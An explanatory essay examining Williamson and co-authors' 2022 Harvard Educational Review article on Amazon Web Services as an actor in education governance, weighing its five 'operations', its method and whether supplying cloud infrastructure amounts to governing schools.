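# Ben Williamson and co-authors on Amazon Web Services in education governance

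## What is the article about, and why did education researchers study Amazon?

*Amazon and the new global connective architectures of education governance* (2022) is an essay by education researchers Ben Williamson, Kalervo Gulson, Carlo Perrotta and Kevin Witzenberger, published in the *Harvard Educational Review* (volume 92, issue 2, pages 231–256). They argue that global technology companies have begun to act as governing organisations in education, because schools, universities and education businesses increasingly run on computing that those companies supply. They use Amazon as their case, and think it may be moving towards a kind of control over public services that people usually associate with states.

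The essay belongs to a symposium, a set of linked papers in one issue, on "Platform Studies in Education". In this literature, a platform is a digital service on which other people and companies meet, work or build things of their own. Nichols and Garcia, who introduced the symposium, treat platforms as markets with several sides, so a teacher who opens a classroom app also enters into relations with its owner and the other firms that do business there. In the companion paper, *Datafication Meets Platformization*, Pangrazio, Stornaiuolo and colleagues (2022) focus on the classroom and ask how teachers and students can use platforms to learn about the data that schooling generates. Kerssens and van Dijck, who responded to both papers, placed the Amazon essay at the other level, where companies build the infrastructure.

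### Cloud computing in one school

Most people know Amazon as a shop, but its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS), which dates from 2006, sells cloud computing. It rents out storage, processing and software over the internet to customers who would otherwise own and run the machines. Amazon stresses that customers get computing on demand and pay as they go. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, adds that customers share a pool of machines and can quickly take up or release capacity with very little involvement from the supplier.

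For years, an ordinary secondary school in England would have kept its own servers, the computers that supply files and services to the others on a network. The Department for Education listed the jobs these servers did in *Cloud computing services* (2017), a guide for school leaders. They included email, staff and pupil files, logins, printing, the school website, the management information system and the teaching platform. Very often each job had its own server, and each server needed licences, maintenance, technical support and eventually replacement. The school paid for all this in large, irregular sums and may have had little idea of the total cost over the system's life.

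A school that rents computing instead of running its own servers has three options. It can rent virtual servers, storage and networking ("infrastructure as a service"), on which its technicians still install and maintain all the software, much as they did in the old server room. It can rent a development platform ("platform as a service"), where the supplier also provides the operating system, programming languages and tools, and the school manages only the applications it puts there. Or it can rent finished software ("software as a service"), such as email or a gradebook, which teachers open in a browser and the supplier hosts, updates and repairs.

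The school also pays a subscription, typically per user, instead of buying equipment. The department expected costs to be steadier and often lower, but warned that schools might need better networks and might have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while. Few schools have to move everything to the cloud. In its current standard, *Cloud solutions*, the department recommends the cloud as an alternative to local servers but accepts that many schools run a mixture of the two, and that door security, building management or cashless catering may still need a machine on site.

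A school mostly wants finished software, and the company that sells it may rent its computing power from another firm. Canvas, for example, is a learning management system, which schools use to handle courses, assignments and grades. The news site EdScoop, in *Canvas affected by Amazon Web Services outage*, put its users at more than 30 million across schools and universities. Its maker, Instructure, uses two AWS regions for its US customers, in Northern Virginia and Oregon (Instructure, 2022). A college that buys Canvas signs a contract with Instructure and may never speak to anyone at Amazon. But when AWS had a major outage one Tuesday, Canvas users got errors and slow pages.

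In *Enclouding Education*, a blog post that the National Education Policy Center republished, Williamson distinguishes two ways Amazon can reach a school. Education companies build their products on the cloud, and he names Pearson, Coursera, Duolingo and ClassDojo among those that run on AWS. Schools, colleges and universities also move their own systems there directly. The Amazon essay covers both.

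An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules by which one program requests data or functions from another. If a homework app needs the list of pupils in a class, it sends a request to the school's records system in the format that system's API requires, and receives either the list or a refusal. Teachers don't see this exchange. The Department for Education wants schools to have secure, documented APIs because they make data easier to move. Researchers interested in power also notice that whoever writes an API decides which requests are possible. Williamson and his co-authors use "connective architecture" to mean all the cloud services, platforms and interfaces that join schools, a technology company and edtech firms, which supply digital technology for teaching, learning or school administration.

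### How computing became a question of governance

Williamson and co-authors define education governance as the "authoritative processes and institutions that are responsible for decision-making" in formal education. Carrigan (2022) quotes this definition in *The growing infrastructural dominance of big tech within education*, a set of notes on the essay. Because the definition includes processes, it covers not only institutions such as ministries but also routines, such as the one an education authority uses to decide which schools need intervention. Such a routine may now consist largely of software.

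Researchers had been moving towards this point for some time through work on school testing. Under test-based accountability, governments judge schools and teachers by their pupils' results in standardised tests. This requires collecting the results, matching them to individual children, storing them for years and turning them into comparisons. *The Infrastructure of Accountability*, by Rutledge, Anagnostopoulos and Jacobsen, attributes the growth of large student data systems in the United States to this kind of accountability and to advances in computing. The systems it examines follow individual children from kindergarten through college and beyond. It observes that many researchers had studied how schools and local education agencies used data, but almost none had studied the state systems that held them. A 2013 book with the same main title makes a similar complaint about the whole field,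 arguing that most education researchers asked whether the data were good and whether people used them well, but overlooked the hidden apparatus that produced the data and moved them about.

In *Digital Education Governance*, Williamson (2016) complained more specifically that little of the substantial literature on data in education policy dealt with the software, the graphics in which officials saw the results, or the technical firms and intermediaries that produced the data. Technical and statistical bodies had long helped to run testing systems. Carrigan reports that the 2022 essay places the technology companies within "networked governance", in which businesses, philanthropies and international organisations take a larger part in running education. For example, an international body might design a test, a foundation might fund a data project and a company might run the database, while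 the ministry keeps the legal authority.

Williamson, Gulson and colleagues summarize their essay in *How Amazon operates in education*. They start from the claim that governing education now depends on processing huge quantities of digital information about student achievement and school performance, and that multinational companies supply the infrastructure and platforms for this. Nichols and Dixon-Román (2024), in *Platform Governance and Education Policy*, grant that platform data could help school systems meet their policy goals, but add that relying on platforms creates policy problems of its own.

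### From Google Classroom to Amazon

All four authors were already researching data and automation in education when they turned to Amazon. Williamson studies data infrastructures in higher education and the role of data science in producing knowledge for policymakers. Gulson asks whether artificial intelligence and other new sciences will substantively change education policy, and Witzenberger researches the automation of education governance. Perrotta studies the social and political accountability of algorithms.

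Perrotta, Gulson, Williamson and Witzenberger had also done a very similar study earlier, on Google Classroom, where many teachers set and collect work. It appeared in the journal *Critical Studies in Education*. Classroom was an obvious choice by then. *Should We be Worried about Google Classroom?*, a plain-language account of the study by Gulson, Perrotta and colleagues, cites Google's figure of more than 100 million active users in April 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools, up from 50 million a month earlier.

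For that study they read what they call "boring technical things": Google's privacy policy, its terms of service, and the documentation for outside developers who want their tools to exchange data with Classroom through its API. They looked at Google's role as the owner that sets the rules of participation, at the API, and at how work shifts among administrators, teachers and parents once the system is in place. Their main finding is that the API determines what counts as a legitimate action inside Classroom. A teacher whose lesson doesn't fit needs extra time and technical skill to make it fit, and many will just go along with what the software allows. A system administrator, rather than the teacher, now tends to decide which outside tools get connected.

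AWS sits a layer below Classroom, and hardly anyone in a school ever looks at it. Perrotta had reason to look because of a separate study. *Programming the platform university* examined an API for learning analytics (the analysis of data about students' learning) in a popular learning management system, and described developers' growing reliance on outside suppliers such as AWS and Google. People in the industry had noticed this shift too. According to the On EdTech Newsletter, Canvas, D2L Brightspace, Blackboard Learn, Schoology and most other edtech platforms had moved to AWS "with little notice".

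Amazon's standing in education was nonetheless hard to judge. Catalano (2018), in *The Missing Tech Giant in Education Technology*, an opinion piece by a former edtech executive, argued that the company was both a sleeping giant of edtech and one of its biggest underreported failures. Four years later, Williamson and colleagues wrote that Amazon's activities in education "remain only hazily documented or understood", despite the attention that the press and regulators gave to the rest of its business. Education researchers had good reason to study Amazon, since a large part of the sector ran on its servers and they had written very little about it.

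### What the method can and cannot show

The journal presents the piece as an "analytical essay", and it draws on Amazon's technical documentation and other public material. Carrigan quotes the authors' description of their method, which is to take platforms apart to "reveal their constitutive components", identify the social, economic and technical processes that produce them, and then trace the effects. In practice, they choose a service, read what Amazon tells customers about it and what customers must agree to, and work out what would change in a school that adopted it. They group their findings into five operations, which range from imposing Amazon's business model on education to taking over the systems in which institutions keep their data.

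Such documents are strong evidence on some points. Programmers rely on developer documentation to build software, so it is usually a reliable guide to what a service does and which requests it accepts. Contract terms bind the customer and state the conditions of access. Marketing copy is good evidence of what a company is trying to sell, though a poor guide to how well it works. For example, AWS's promise to give school districts "a comprehensive picture of student performance" shows how Amazon would like districts to run.

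The essay does not establish whether any district bought the service, connected its records to it, looked at the picture and then treated any pupil differently. Finding that out would take interviews, procurement records, usage data or observation in a district office. This is a serious limit for an essay about governance, because governing has to affect someone. The "effects" it describes are best read as ones that the design and the terms make likely, and the size of each has yet to be measured.

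The authors seem well aware of this. Gulson and colleagues wrote that more work was needed on how people use Google Classroom, and they invited teachers to say whether the analysis rang true. The authors are also careful about Amazon. They write in the abstract that the company is "potentially developing" dominance over the sector's infrastructure, and in their summary that its software "might substitute" for existing ways of carrying out policy. People who cite the essay as claiming outright that Amazon governs education leave out these qualifiers.

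Carrigan, who admires the essay and accepts its conclusions, objects to the method on different grounds. Another tradition in platform studies, associated with scholars such as Jean Burgess and Nancy Baym, holds that users help to make a platform because they develop their own habits and cultures, and the company then has to respond to these. A researcher who starts from the company's strategy can easily end up treating everyone else as a means of carrying it out. Carrigan's example is the international community around AWS's education programmes, which he estimates involves hundreds of thousands of people. He thinks the essay reduces all their dealings with one another to Amazon's purpose in bringing them together.

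He concedes that the point has less force for back-end systems than for services that people use directly. That seems right, since people are unlikely to develop much of a culture around a storage server. But IT staff at schools and universities still make choices about back-end systems. They can negotiate a contract, delay a migration for a year or keep a server on site to run the doors, and Amazon's public documentation is very unlikely to include these decisions.

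## By what means does the article say Amazon governs education?

Williamson and colleagues say Amazon influences education through five "operations". It brings its way of charging into schools (inscribing), trains people on its tools (habituating), puts its software between students and their records (interfacing), hosts the companies that sell to schools (platforming), and takes over the machines that schools used to run (re-infrastructuring). Carrigan accepts these descriptions but sees the operations mainly as lock-in mechanisms, which make it harder for an institution to leave. This is a narrower claim than saying Amazon governs education, because a supplier can be hard to leave and still have little say in what its customers do.

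### Renting the cloud (inscribing)

Williamson and his co-authors use "inscribing" to describe how technology companies impress their business models on education. They call AWS a "landlord" and its fees "rent" because it rents out its computing. In the post that the National Education Policy Center republished, Williamson draws on Jathan Sadowski, who argues that firms selling things "as a service" keep all the rights of an owner while customers pay for limited access. Sadowski thinks customers give up data as well as money for that access.

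The article's evidence consists of contracts and advertising. To use AWS, a college has to accept terms of access, a pay-as-you-go plan and an agreement about data. AWS also advertises "on-demand learning" and "campus automation", and Williamson and his co-authors think this language encourages schools to imagine education itself working like the cloud. The contracts are good evidence that the business model has reached education. A finance officer who sees the bill rise with use may start to question whether the university needs ten years of lecture recordings. There is much less evidence that the pricing changes how anyone teaches. It is also harder to show that AWS collects rent in data than in money, because storing a school's records for a fee is different from using them.

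Williamson and co-authors note that AWS brought in more than 60% of Amazon's operating profit. The share is still about that size. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS earned $45.6 billion of the company's $80.0 billion operating income in 2025, or 57%, on only 18% of its sales. The share was about 63% in the third quarter of 2026, going by the figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

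These numbers show how much Amazon depends on AWS, but they aren't evidence that education matters much to AWS. AWS counts over 17,000 education customers, from primary schools to edtech firms, but universities, at least, seem to account for little of its revenue. Ethical Consumer, a British research organisation, found that 92 UK universities had spent a little over £63 million with Amazon in three years, including ordinary purchases through Amazon Business. At its late-2026 sales rate, AWS takes in the universities' average annual spending in less than two hours. The total excludes what universities pay indirectly, through subscriptions to products such as Canvas that run on AWS.

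### Training future users (habituating)

AWS Educate is a free online programme in cloud computing for students and teachers. Its "Cloud Career Pathways" match courses to jobs such as data scientist. Students earn badges, and Amazon measures them against a competency framework based on labour market data. Williamson and colleagues argue that the programme accustoms people to AWS, so that many of them later become paying users. They also believe public education should cultivate informed citizens, and object that AWS Educate promotes education as small bundles of job training.

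Some of this training has become part of formal courses. AWS worked with 19 community colleges and high schools in the Los Angeles area on a cloud computing certificate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nurturing innovation* (2019), and with a Virginia community college on a course for US Marines.

Williamson and co-authors attribute a target of 29 million learners by 2025 to AWS Educate, but the target covered more than that programme. When Amazon (2020) announced the target, its free training also included a 12-week course for unemployed people, material for experienced IT professionals and a two-day class in splicing fibre optic cable. Amazon later reported that it had passed the target more than a year early, with over 31 million learners. Because that total covers all this training, it is a poor measure of Amazon's reach into schools and universities. It also doesn't show how many learners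 finished a course or became customers.

AWS Educate is still running, and people can use it without opening an AWS account, which seems an odd choice if the main aim is to turn them into customers. A newer scheme fits the article's argument better. In August 2026, AWS launched Student Rewards, which gives verified students in higher education a year of premium training (AWS, 2026). Students earn badges for publishing articles and commenting on an AWS site. They receive $10 to spend on AWS for seven badges, another $20 for fourteen, and a voucher for a $100 certification exam for twenty-one. According to the announcement, today's students "may well become our customers and collaborators tomorrow".

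EdTech Magazine notes in *AWS Program Gives College Students Access to AI and Cloud Resources* (2026) that AWS has no partnerships with the universities whose students take part in Student Rewards. The program is good evidence of habituation but rather poor evidence of governance, because Amazon deals directly with adults and no university has to change anything.

Amazon Future Engineer, a separate programme started in 2019, is more closely tied to schools. It offers coding lessons from kindergarten onwards, teacher training, university scholarships and paid internships at Amazon. In the United States it reaches more than 550,000 students a year in over 5,000 schools, according to Balán (2025), in *The hidden curriculum of the Amazon future engineer educational program*. A hidden curriculum is what schools teach without saying so, and Balán thinks that here it consists of Amazon's interests.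 Her best evidence is the scripted lesson plans, in which the teacher's role is to deliver content that others designed. She also objects that the materials teach coding and problem-solving but rarely deal with ethics or the environment.

This argument is based on the programme's language and design, with no data from pupils or teachers, and a teacher can always depart from a script. Balán's suggestion that Amazon may be collecting data about the children is weaker still, since she infers it from the company's wider business rather than from the programme itself. But scripted lessons do bear on what happens in a classroom, unlike a badge scheme for undergraduates.

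### Voice assistants on campus (interfacing)

The article's main example of interfacing is the Alexa Education Skills Kit, a set of standards for connecting Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to other companies' education products. (A "skill" is roughly an app for Alexa.) The kit centred on an API that Amazon previewed in 2019. Parents could use it to ask about their child's grades and behaviour at school, and university students could ask about assignments, according to Campus Technology's *New Alexa Education Skill API Enables Voice Control of Ed Tech* (2019).

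When a student asks Alexa what homework is due, Amazon's software interprets the question and sends a request to the learning management system, which returns the list for Alexa to read aloud. In *The Alexa Education Skill API Preview*, Amazon told developers that it would handle the voice model and that students wouldn't need to name the product they wanted. This was convenient for small edtech firms, and it also meant that Amazon decided which questions the system could recognise. The API had set formats for courses, coursework, grades, student profiles and messages from school.

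Williamson and colleagues expected a "cascade of automation" in which campuses would collect voice data, the cloud would analyse it and students would receive automatic replies. They also thought this would make people more used to monitoring.

Saint Louis University went further with Alexa than most universities, putting about 2,300 Echo Dots, Amazon's small smart speakers, in its student rooms in 2018. It had first tested them in 20 rooms for six weeks, with a competitor's device in 20 others, and EdScoop reported that the students clearly preferred Amazon's. According to the university, a development firm called n-Powered wrote its custom Alexa skill, which ran on AWS, and the university managed the speakers through Alexa for Business.

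The speakers had a fairly modest role. On its help page, *Ask SLU*, Saint Louis University lists more than 800 questions that the skill could answer, such as where to eat and when the next bus would come. The university also tells students there that administrators can't access anything students say to Alexa, and that students can mute or unplug the device. The skill served as a help desk and shows little sign of the automated feedback on coursework that worried the authors.

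Amazon withdrew the Education Skill API on 11 June 2021, about a year before the essay came out, according to *Deprecated Features*, its list for developers. Developers can still use Amazon's general tools to build a skill that reads out grades, but the education standard is gone. AWS also describes Alexa for Business as retired. Saint Louis University still mentions Alexa on its help page, though it now offers a chatbot and text messages as well.

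The article describes in the present tense how Alexa carries automation into everyday routines, but its main example, an API, had already closed. This is a real problem for the interfacing claim. One could reply that the closure shows Amazon's power, since any firm that had built on the API had to rebuild or give up. Strüver's *Innovating Alexa amid the Rise of Large Language Models* offers some support for this reply. He interviewed members of university teams that built software for Alexa in Amazon's competitions, and describes how Amazon set the goals, tools and contractual rules and could alter the platform as it liked. But he also notes that Amazon had cut its investment in Alexa because of poor business figures, before the success of ChatGPT revived its interest. I think Amazon had a lot of power over an interface that mattered very little to education.

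### Hosting the edtech industry (platforming)

The claim about platforming is better supported, because so many education companies run on AWS. Besides Coursera, Duolingo and ClassDojo, Williamson lists the tutoring app Byju's and 2U, which runs online courses for universities. Amazon also looks for such firms when they are small. In 2017 it started AWS EdStart, a programme for education startups that operated in 34 countries by mid-2019. Startups got training, facilities and discounts. According to AWS, members could also take a 15-hour course on building for Alexa, with monthly calls from the Alexa team. More recently, Amazon has committed $100 million over five years to organisations that build digital learning tools with its cloud and AI services.

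A startup in this position signs AWS's contract, builds with AWS's databases and analytics, and grows on AWS's servers. Williamson and colleagues conclude that its product can exist only within AWS's contractual rules and technical limits. That is true, but a shop is bound by its lease in the same way, and AWS's terms don't determine which Spanish verbs Duolingo teaches first or how ClassDojo awards points.

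AWS has more influence when it supplies a component of the product. For example, developers have built Amazon Rekognition, a service that analyses images and faces, into software that watches students during online exams. An exam company that would have struggled to develop facial analysis can rent it, and can then offer universities a form of surveillance they might not otherwise have had. Even so, the exam company chose to add the feature and the universities chose to buy it. Williamson acknowledges in the National Education Policy Center post that "very little is known" about how cloud APIs shape education products.

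### Moving a district's records (re-infrastructuring)

In re-infrastructuring, an institution moves its own systems to AWS, often along with the records they hold. Williamson and colleagues say this creates a hierarchy, with AWS at the top, edtech companies in the middle and schools at the bottom. In the paper's abstract, they describe the operation as Amazon "seeking market dominance" over education's key information infrastructures. That is a separate claim from saying that institutions move to AWS, since schools can move one at a time without Amazon becoming dominant. A migration guide can show that Amazon wants the business, but not how large its market share is.

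The most important part of AWS for governance is the data lake, which stores many kinds of data so that they can be analysed together. AWS advertises machine learning that can "identify at-risk students and target interventions".

The district copies attendance, grades and past test results from its student records system into the data lake, and adds logins and late assignments from its learning management system. An analyst trains a model on data from earlier pupils, whose results the district already knows. The model then estimates each current pupil's chance of failing a course this year, as a score between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, and every pupil who scores above it appears on a counsellor's list as "at risk". The counsellor might call a parent, arrange tutoring or decide that the model is wrong.

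If 1,000 of the pupils would fail a course without help, a model with a threshold of 0.7 might flag 400 pupils, 300 of them correctly, and miss 700 who needed help. With a threshold of 0.4, it might flag 1,300, 750 correctly and 550 wrongly, and miss only 250. No technical fact settles which threshold is better. The higher one looks sensible if the counsellors have time for only 400 meetings, and false alarms matter a great deal if the "help" is a move to a lower class.

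| Choice | Who makes it | What AWS supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | District officials, within what their record systems can export | Storage and tools for bringing the data in |
| Which model, and what it predicts | The district's analysts, a contractor or an edtech firm | Machine learning tools, and sometimes help with building |
| Where to set the threshold | Whoever configures the system, which may be the edtech firm | The software that applies it |
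| What to do about a flagged pupil | Counsellors, teachers and school leaders | Nothing directly |

AWS doesn't have to make any of the four choices to influence the district, because it has already made this kind of prediction cheap and advertised it as what a modern district does. If the district buys a finished product, the edtech firm may well have already chosen the model and the threshold. In that case the firm, in the middle layer of the article's hierarchy, has more influence over the pupil than AWS at the top.

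AWS can also help design the tools that colleges use. Kern Community College District in California worked with AWS to build a course recommendation tool that uses machine learning to study the courses students take and help advisers intervene early. AWS lists better retention and graduation rates among the benefits but gives no figures on its education page. Although the advisers still do the intervening, a company that helps design such a tool has more influence than one that only stores the records.

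### What AWS sells to education now

Since the essay appeared, AWS has added generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Its main service of this kind is Amazon Bedrock, where customers pay to use models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Customers can also use AgentCore to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. These are general business products that AWS also offers to education.

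Some of the uses are administrative. Illinois Institute of Technology had 60,000 pages of international transcripts to process, and AWS presents its work with the university as a way to avoid weeks of manual labour. Others are closer to teaching. The classroom app Seesaw used Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, to build an AI reading assessment. AWS says teachers in a California district have used it. AWS's *Building the AI-ready workforce of tomorrow* also points universities to Claude for Education, an Anthropic assistant they can buy through AWS's marketplace. The assistant asks students questions to guide them towards an answer instead of simply providing one.

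Seesaw's tool extends platforming, and the transcript work extends re-infrastructuring. Habituating now extends to AI too. According to AWS, a 2026 scholarship scheme aims to teach 100,000 learners generative AI through hands-on use of AWS's own tools, including Bedrock. Inscribing continues in the pricing, because customers can pay for a model by the token, a small piece of text. The bill for a university that pays this way depends on how much its students and staff use the model.

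Interfacing has changed the most. Chatbots can now do what Williamson and his co-authors expected of Alexa, and much more, but the model that answers the student often belongs to another company. Amazon promotes Bedrock partly by saying that customers can switch between models without rewriting their code. That makes a university less dependent on any one AI developer, though it would still rent all the models through AWS.

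## Does supplying the infrastructure amount to governing?

A supplier could carry out all five operations and still govern nobody. To get from supplying schools to governing them, Williamson and colleagues need a further argument. Their summary supports one with four steps:

1. Schools, universities and edtech firms come to depend on AWS.
2. AWS's contracts, APIs and technical limits fix what they can do with it.
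3. Rules of this sort take effect inside schools whenever the software runs, whereas policy acts from a distance.
4. AWS therefore exercises authority that education ministries used to hold.

Suppose a ministry wants schools to follow up absences. If it publishes guidance, some schools will act on it and others won't. But if the attendance software emails a parent after the third missed day, the rule applies at once in every school that uses it, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Williamson and his co-authors call such rules "programmable" and contrast them with policy "mandated from afar".

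Williamson and his co-authors describe the first two steps as already happening. They are more careful about the rest, forecasting that software rules "might substitute" for existing models of governance and that AWS can use its capacity "potentially to fulfil" roles that belong to ministries. The third step has some basis in current practice, because school software already enforces many rules, but AWS rarely writes them. The attendance rule would come from the software firm or from the school's own settings.

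In the abstract, Williamson and colleagues go further than the hedged forecasts and argue that technology companies "have begun acting as governance organizations". The two are consistent only if "governance" has a looser meaning in the abstract. In networked governance, a foundation that funds a data project takes part in governing without being able to order anyone to do anything, and Amazon clearly takes part in that sense. But Williamson and colleagues define education governance by its *authoritative* processes and institutions, and the fourth step is about authority. They also write that AWS governs how schools and edtech companies use cloud services. Anyone who runs a service governs its use in this way, which is much less than governing education.

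### The state-like corporation

The theory behind the fourth step comes from *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon 2020), a paper mostly about governments. It describes a "dataist" state, which treats society as flows of data and thinks it is governing well when events match its predictions. Fourcade and Gordon argue that such a state invites competition. Once it presents itself as a source of statistics and a provider of digital services, people can compare it with companies that do the same things. Companies are generally better at digital services, and they can rank customers and charge them different prices, while the law requires a state to treat its citizens equally. Some companies may then come to look at least as legitimate as the state, by standards the state itself chose.

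This applies fairly well to schools. If a ministry thinks its main job is to spot struggling pupils in the data, a company with better software starts to seem more capable of doing the ministry's job.

Fourcade and Gordon identify two ways companies make rules. One is through code. Here they follow the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software design regulates what people do just as law does. The other is through the data sharing agreement, a contract that sets out which data two organisations will share, what each may do with them and at what cost. Fourcade and Gordon call it a "legal protocol", by analogy with the technical protocols that let computers communicate. They give the example of Amazon's contract with Britain's National Health Service, which let the company use health information to build new products without paying the service a share.

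They also say that power is state-like when it reaches everyone, reaches deep, never expires, and feeds back to its source when used. AWS meets these criteria only in part. It can reach deep into a district that keeps all its records there, and the fees and experience it gains help it expand. But it doesn't reach schools whose systems and suppliers all use another cloud, and its contracts can end, even if leaving is expensive.

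The education examples in *Learning Like a State* are mostly products that pupils and staff use directly, such as tutoring and college counselling software, rather than the servers they run on. Fourcade and Gordon also quote an earlier piece by Williamson on companies as "shadow education ministries". The essay on Amazon and the theory it borrows are therefore not fully independent, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

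Carrigan credits Fourcade and Gordon with the term "cyberdelegation", which he explains as public institutions outsourcing digital work that they can't do themselves. Fourcade and Gordon credit the term to the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and use it more narrowly, for the delegation of a public agency's decisions to artificially intelligent systems. They also describe outsourcing. For example, courts in the United States use a company's tool to assess defendants' risk, and many police forces use software from Palantir, a data analysis firm. The distinction matters for AWS because a district that moves its files to Amazon has outsourced storage, but it has delegated a decision only if a model's score determines what happens to a pupil.

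### Rules written into an API

The best evidence that technical rules can govern other organisations comes from Facebook. In *The Technicity of Platform Governance* (2021), van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues used archived developer pages to reconstruct how Facebook's APIs changed between 2006 and 2020. At first, an outside app could read a user's profile, photos, events and list of friends by default. From 2010 it had to list the data it wanted. From 2014 it could see only those friends who had installed the same app, and Facebook reviewed most requests for data. In 2018, after the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Facebook began returning empty answers to many requests, including those for a user's education or job history. It didn't delete these fields straight away because that would have broken apps that relied on them.

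Facebook presented the reviews as a way to protect privacy. Internal documents show that it also used them to judge whether an app gave it enough data in return, and that it wanted to keep valuable data from competitors. Developers had no vote on any of this. Van der Vlist and colleagues conclude that API specifications enforce a platform's policy and strategy, and one of their cases shows that code can be much stronger than a written rule. Facebook's advertising policy already prohibited discriminatory housing adverts, yet advertisers could still select an option that excluded people by ethnic group. Facebook first reworded the policy and removed the option only later, when it faced public pressure and several lawsuits.

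In the post that the National Education Policy Center republished, Williamson applies this research to Google and AWS, whose APIs set the terms on which education companies can connect to their clouds. The research fits Google Classroom well, because Google controls the classes and rosters that other firms want to reach, but it fits AWS's basic services less well. Facebook held information about people that developers couldn't get anywhere else, whereas an edtech company that stores its files on AWS is mostly retrieving its own files. The withdrawn Alexa education API was closer to the Facebook case, but little in education depended on it.

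The Facebook history also shows that governments and courts can influence an API even when a company controls it. Facebook removed one advertising category in France and then across Europe because of local laws, and changed others as part of a legal settlement.

### Isn't this just like electricity?

Dependence and technical rules, the first two steps of the argument, aren't enough to show that a supplier governs education. A school can't open without electricity, for example. The electricity company writes the contract, sets the price and can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and every machine in the building has to suit the voltage, yet nobody concludes that the company governs education.

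Public bodies also keep powers that no cloud company has. A school district decides whether to buy, a university negotiates and signs its contract, and legislators can pass laws that bind both buyer and seller. Danish authorities effectively banned Google's cloud services from schools. Fourcade and Gordon's own account supports this objection. They observe that the state is often a party to data sharing agreements, enforces privacy law on them and interprets them in court, and they describe the private architecture of the internet as "always backed and permitted by the state".

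Electricity companies have limited power over schools partly because governments regulate them, often including their prices and their duty to supply. Defending AWS as a mere utility, like an electricity company, therefore gives a reason to regulate it like one. Fourcade and Gordon suggest turning basic digital infrastructure into public utilities where this is feasible. But this argument for regulation concerns Amazon's power over its customers' bills and continuity of service, and a supplier could abuse that power badly without deciding anything about education.

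The claim that public bodies choose also has a gap. Kerssens, in *Valuing autonomy of teacher and child in cloud classrooms*, reports that more than half of Dutch primary schools use adaptive learning platforms, which adjust exercises to each child. These platforms increasingly run on big technology companies' machine learning services, often without the school knowing. Snappet, one of these platforms, uses Amazon's. A school that chooses Snappet without knowing Amazon is involved can hardly be said to have chosen AWS.

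The best reply to the electricity objection is that cloud services can affect what a school records, what it predicts from the records and whom it then acts on, whereas electricity has no bearing on what a school does with it. A school gets the same current whether or not it sorts pupils by ability. In their summary, Williamson and colleagues argue that AWS promotes full migration as a way to make students, staff and buildings "more intelligible from data", and so easier to target. Nichols and Dixon-Román similarly warn that platforms tie institutions' decisions to the logic of code, algorithms and data.

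Fourcade and Gordon give examples of how much can depend on the choice of data. Researchers found that a measure of people's health needs actually measured what their care had cost, that a measure of crime tracked police activity, and that a measure of harm to children tracked officials' past decisions. A school model could have the same problem. If it learns from past referrals to a counsellor, it predicts which pupils adults would have referred, and may miss quiet pupils who are struggling just as much. Whoever chooses that measure is making a decision about education, which an electricity company does not have to do when it supplies a school.

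### Who decided what in the data lake?

So the reply shows that cloud services differ from electricity. Whether it shows that *Amazon* governs depends on who makes these decisions, and real data lakes give some indication of who does.

In Michigan, an association of school administrators ran a feasibility study in spring 2024 and found that districts' data was fragmented across systems. It then set out to build a statewide data lake, starting with about 100 of some 875 districts, according to GovTech's *New Data Lake Signals a Shift in How States Use Information* (2025). The project director said the design should start from what teachers need to know to improve their teaching. AWS gave the project an award. The administrators had done similar work before, through a hub that Michigan had run since 2013 to standardise and share school data. They hope eventually to have one store for the state's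 whole education system. That would give its host considerable leverage, but the plan to centralise came from the schools' side.

Ohio State University is a clearer case of a customer using AWS. According to a customer story on AWS's blog, the university's leaders decided to redesign their data systems during a migration, and its data team chose Amazon's Redshift database to replace an Oracle system on the university's own machines. A customer story on a seller's blog will naturally show the customer in charge, but this one names the people who chose the design, and they worked for the university.

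Amazon's influence is easier to see in its pricing. In *Building a data lake at your university for academic and research success*, AWS offered education institutions up to 45% off some kinds of storage. The discount covered storage for data that customers seldom read, including archives, which makes it cheaper to keep records that nobody has yet found a use for. Fourcade and Gordon say that organisations already tend to collect data without a particular purpose. A discount like this encourages the habit, and a university that has kept ten years of logins is more likely to try to predict something from them.

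If a district moved its data lake from AWS to Microsoft but kept the same data, model and threshold, the same pupils would appear on the counsellor's list. If it stayed with AWS but let a different edtech firm choose the model, the list could change completely. This comparison suggests that most of the power over individual pupils lies with the district and the firm that configures the prediction, rather than with Amazon.

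A defender of the essay could answer that the test proves too little, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell districts the same picture of what a modern school system does, and changing supplier wouldn't change that picture. This is a good point, but it turns a claim about Amazon into one about the cloud industry. It also describes persuasion, which can have a large effect on education while leaving the authority to decide with officials. Consultants and lobbyists also shape what officials want to buy in this way. The third step holds only if AWS's own rules act on pupils and teachers, and neither the Michigan case nor the Ohio State case is an example of that.

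The reply is strongest where AWS helps design the software, as it did with the Californian college district's course recommendations. When AWS only stores data, the comparison with electricity is fairly sound.

### Lock-in, schools and teachers

Carrigan reads the five operations as lock-in. This reading fits the first step, dependence, and does not depend on any of the later ones. It also explains why institutions accept the arrangement. Amazon's technical support and range of compatible services make things easier for institutions that use its system, so they have reasons to stay besides the difficulty of leaving.

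Carrigan's complaint that such research can reduce users to "objects of change" bears directly on the governance claim. If university staff can refuse a tool or push their managers to renegotiate, the outcomes that AWS's documents suggest are likely may never happen. Carrigan concedes that staff can often change things only by acting together, for example through trade unions and learned societies. He gives no example of staff changing a cloud contract this way, so his objection identifies where resistance might come from but doesn't establish how much exists.

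Kerssens and van Dijck (2022), in *Governed by Edtech?*, make the question more precise by dividing pedagogical autonomy into the institutional autonomy of schools and the professional autonomy of teachers. Schools may lose theirs as education becomes part of a global digital infrastructure, and teachers may lose theirs as platforms enter their classroom routines. The Amazon essay mainly concerns the autonomy of schools.

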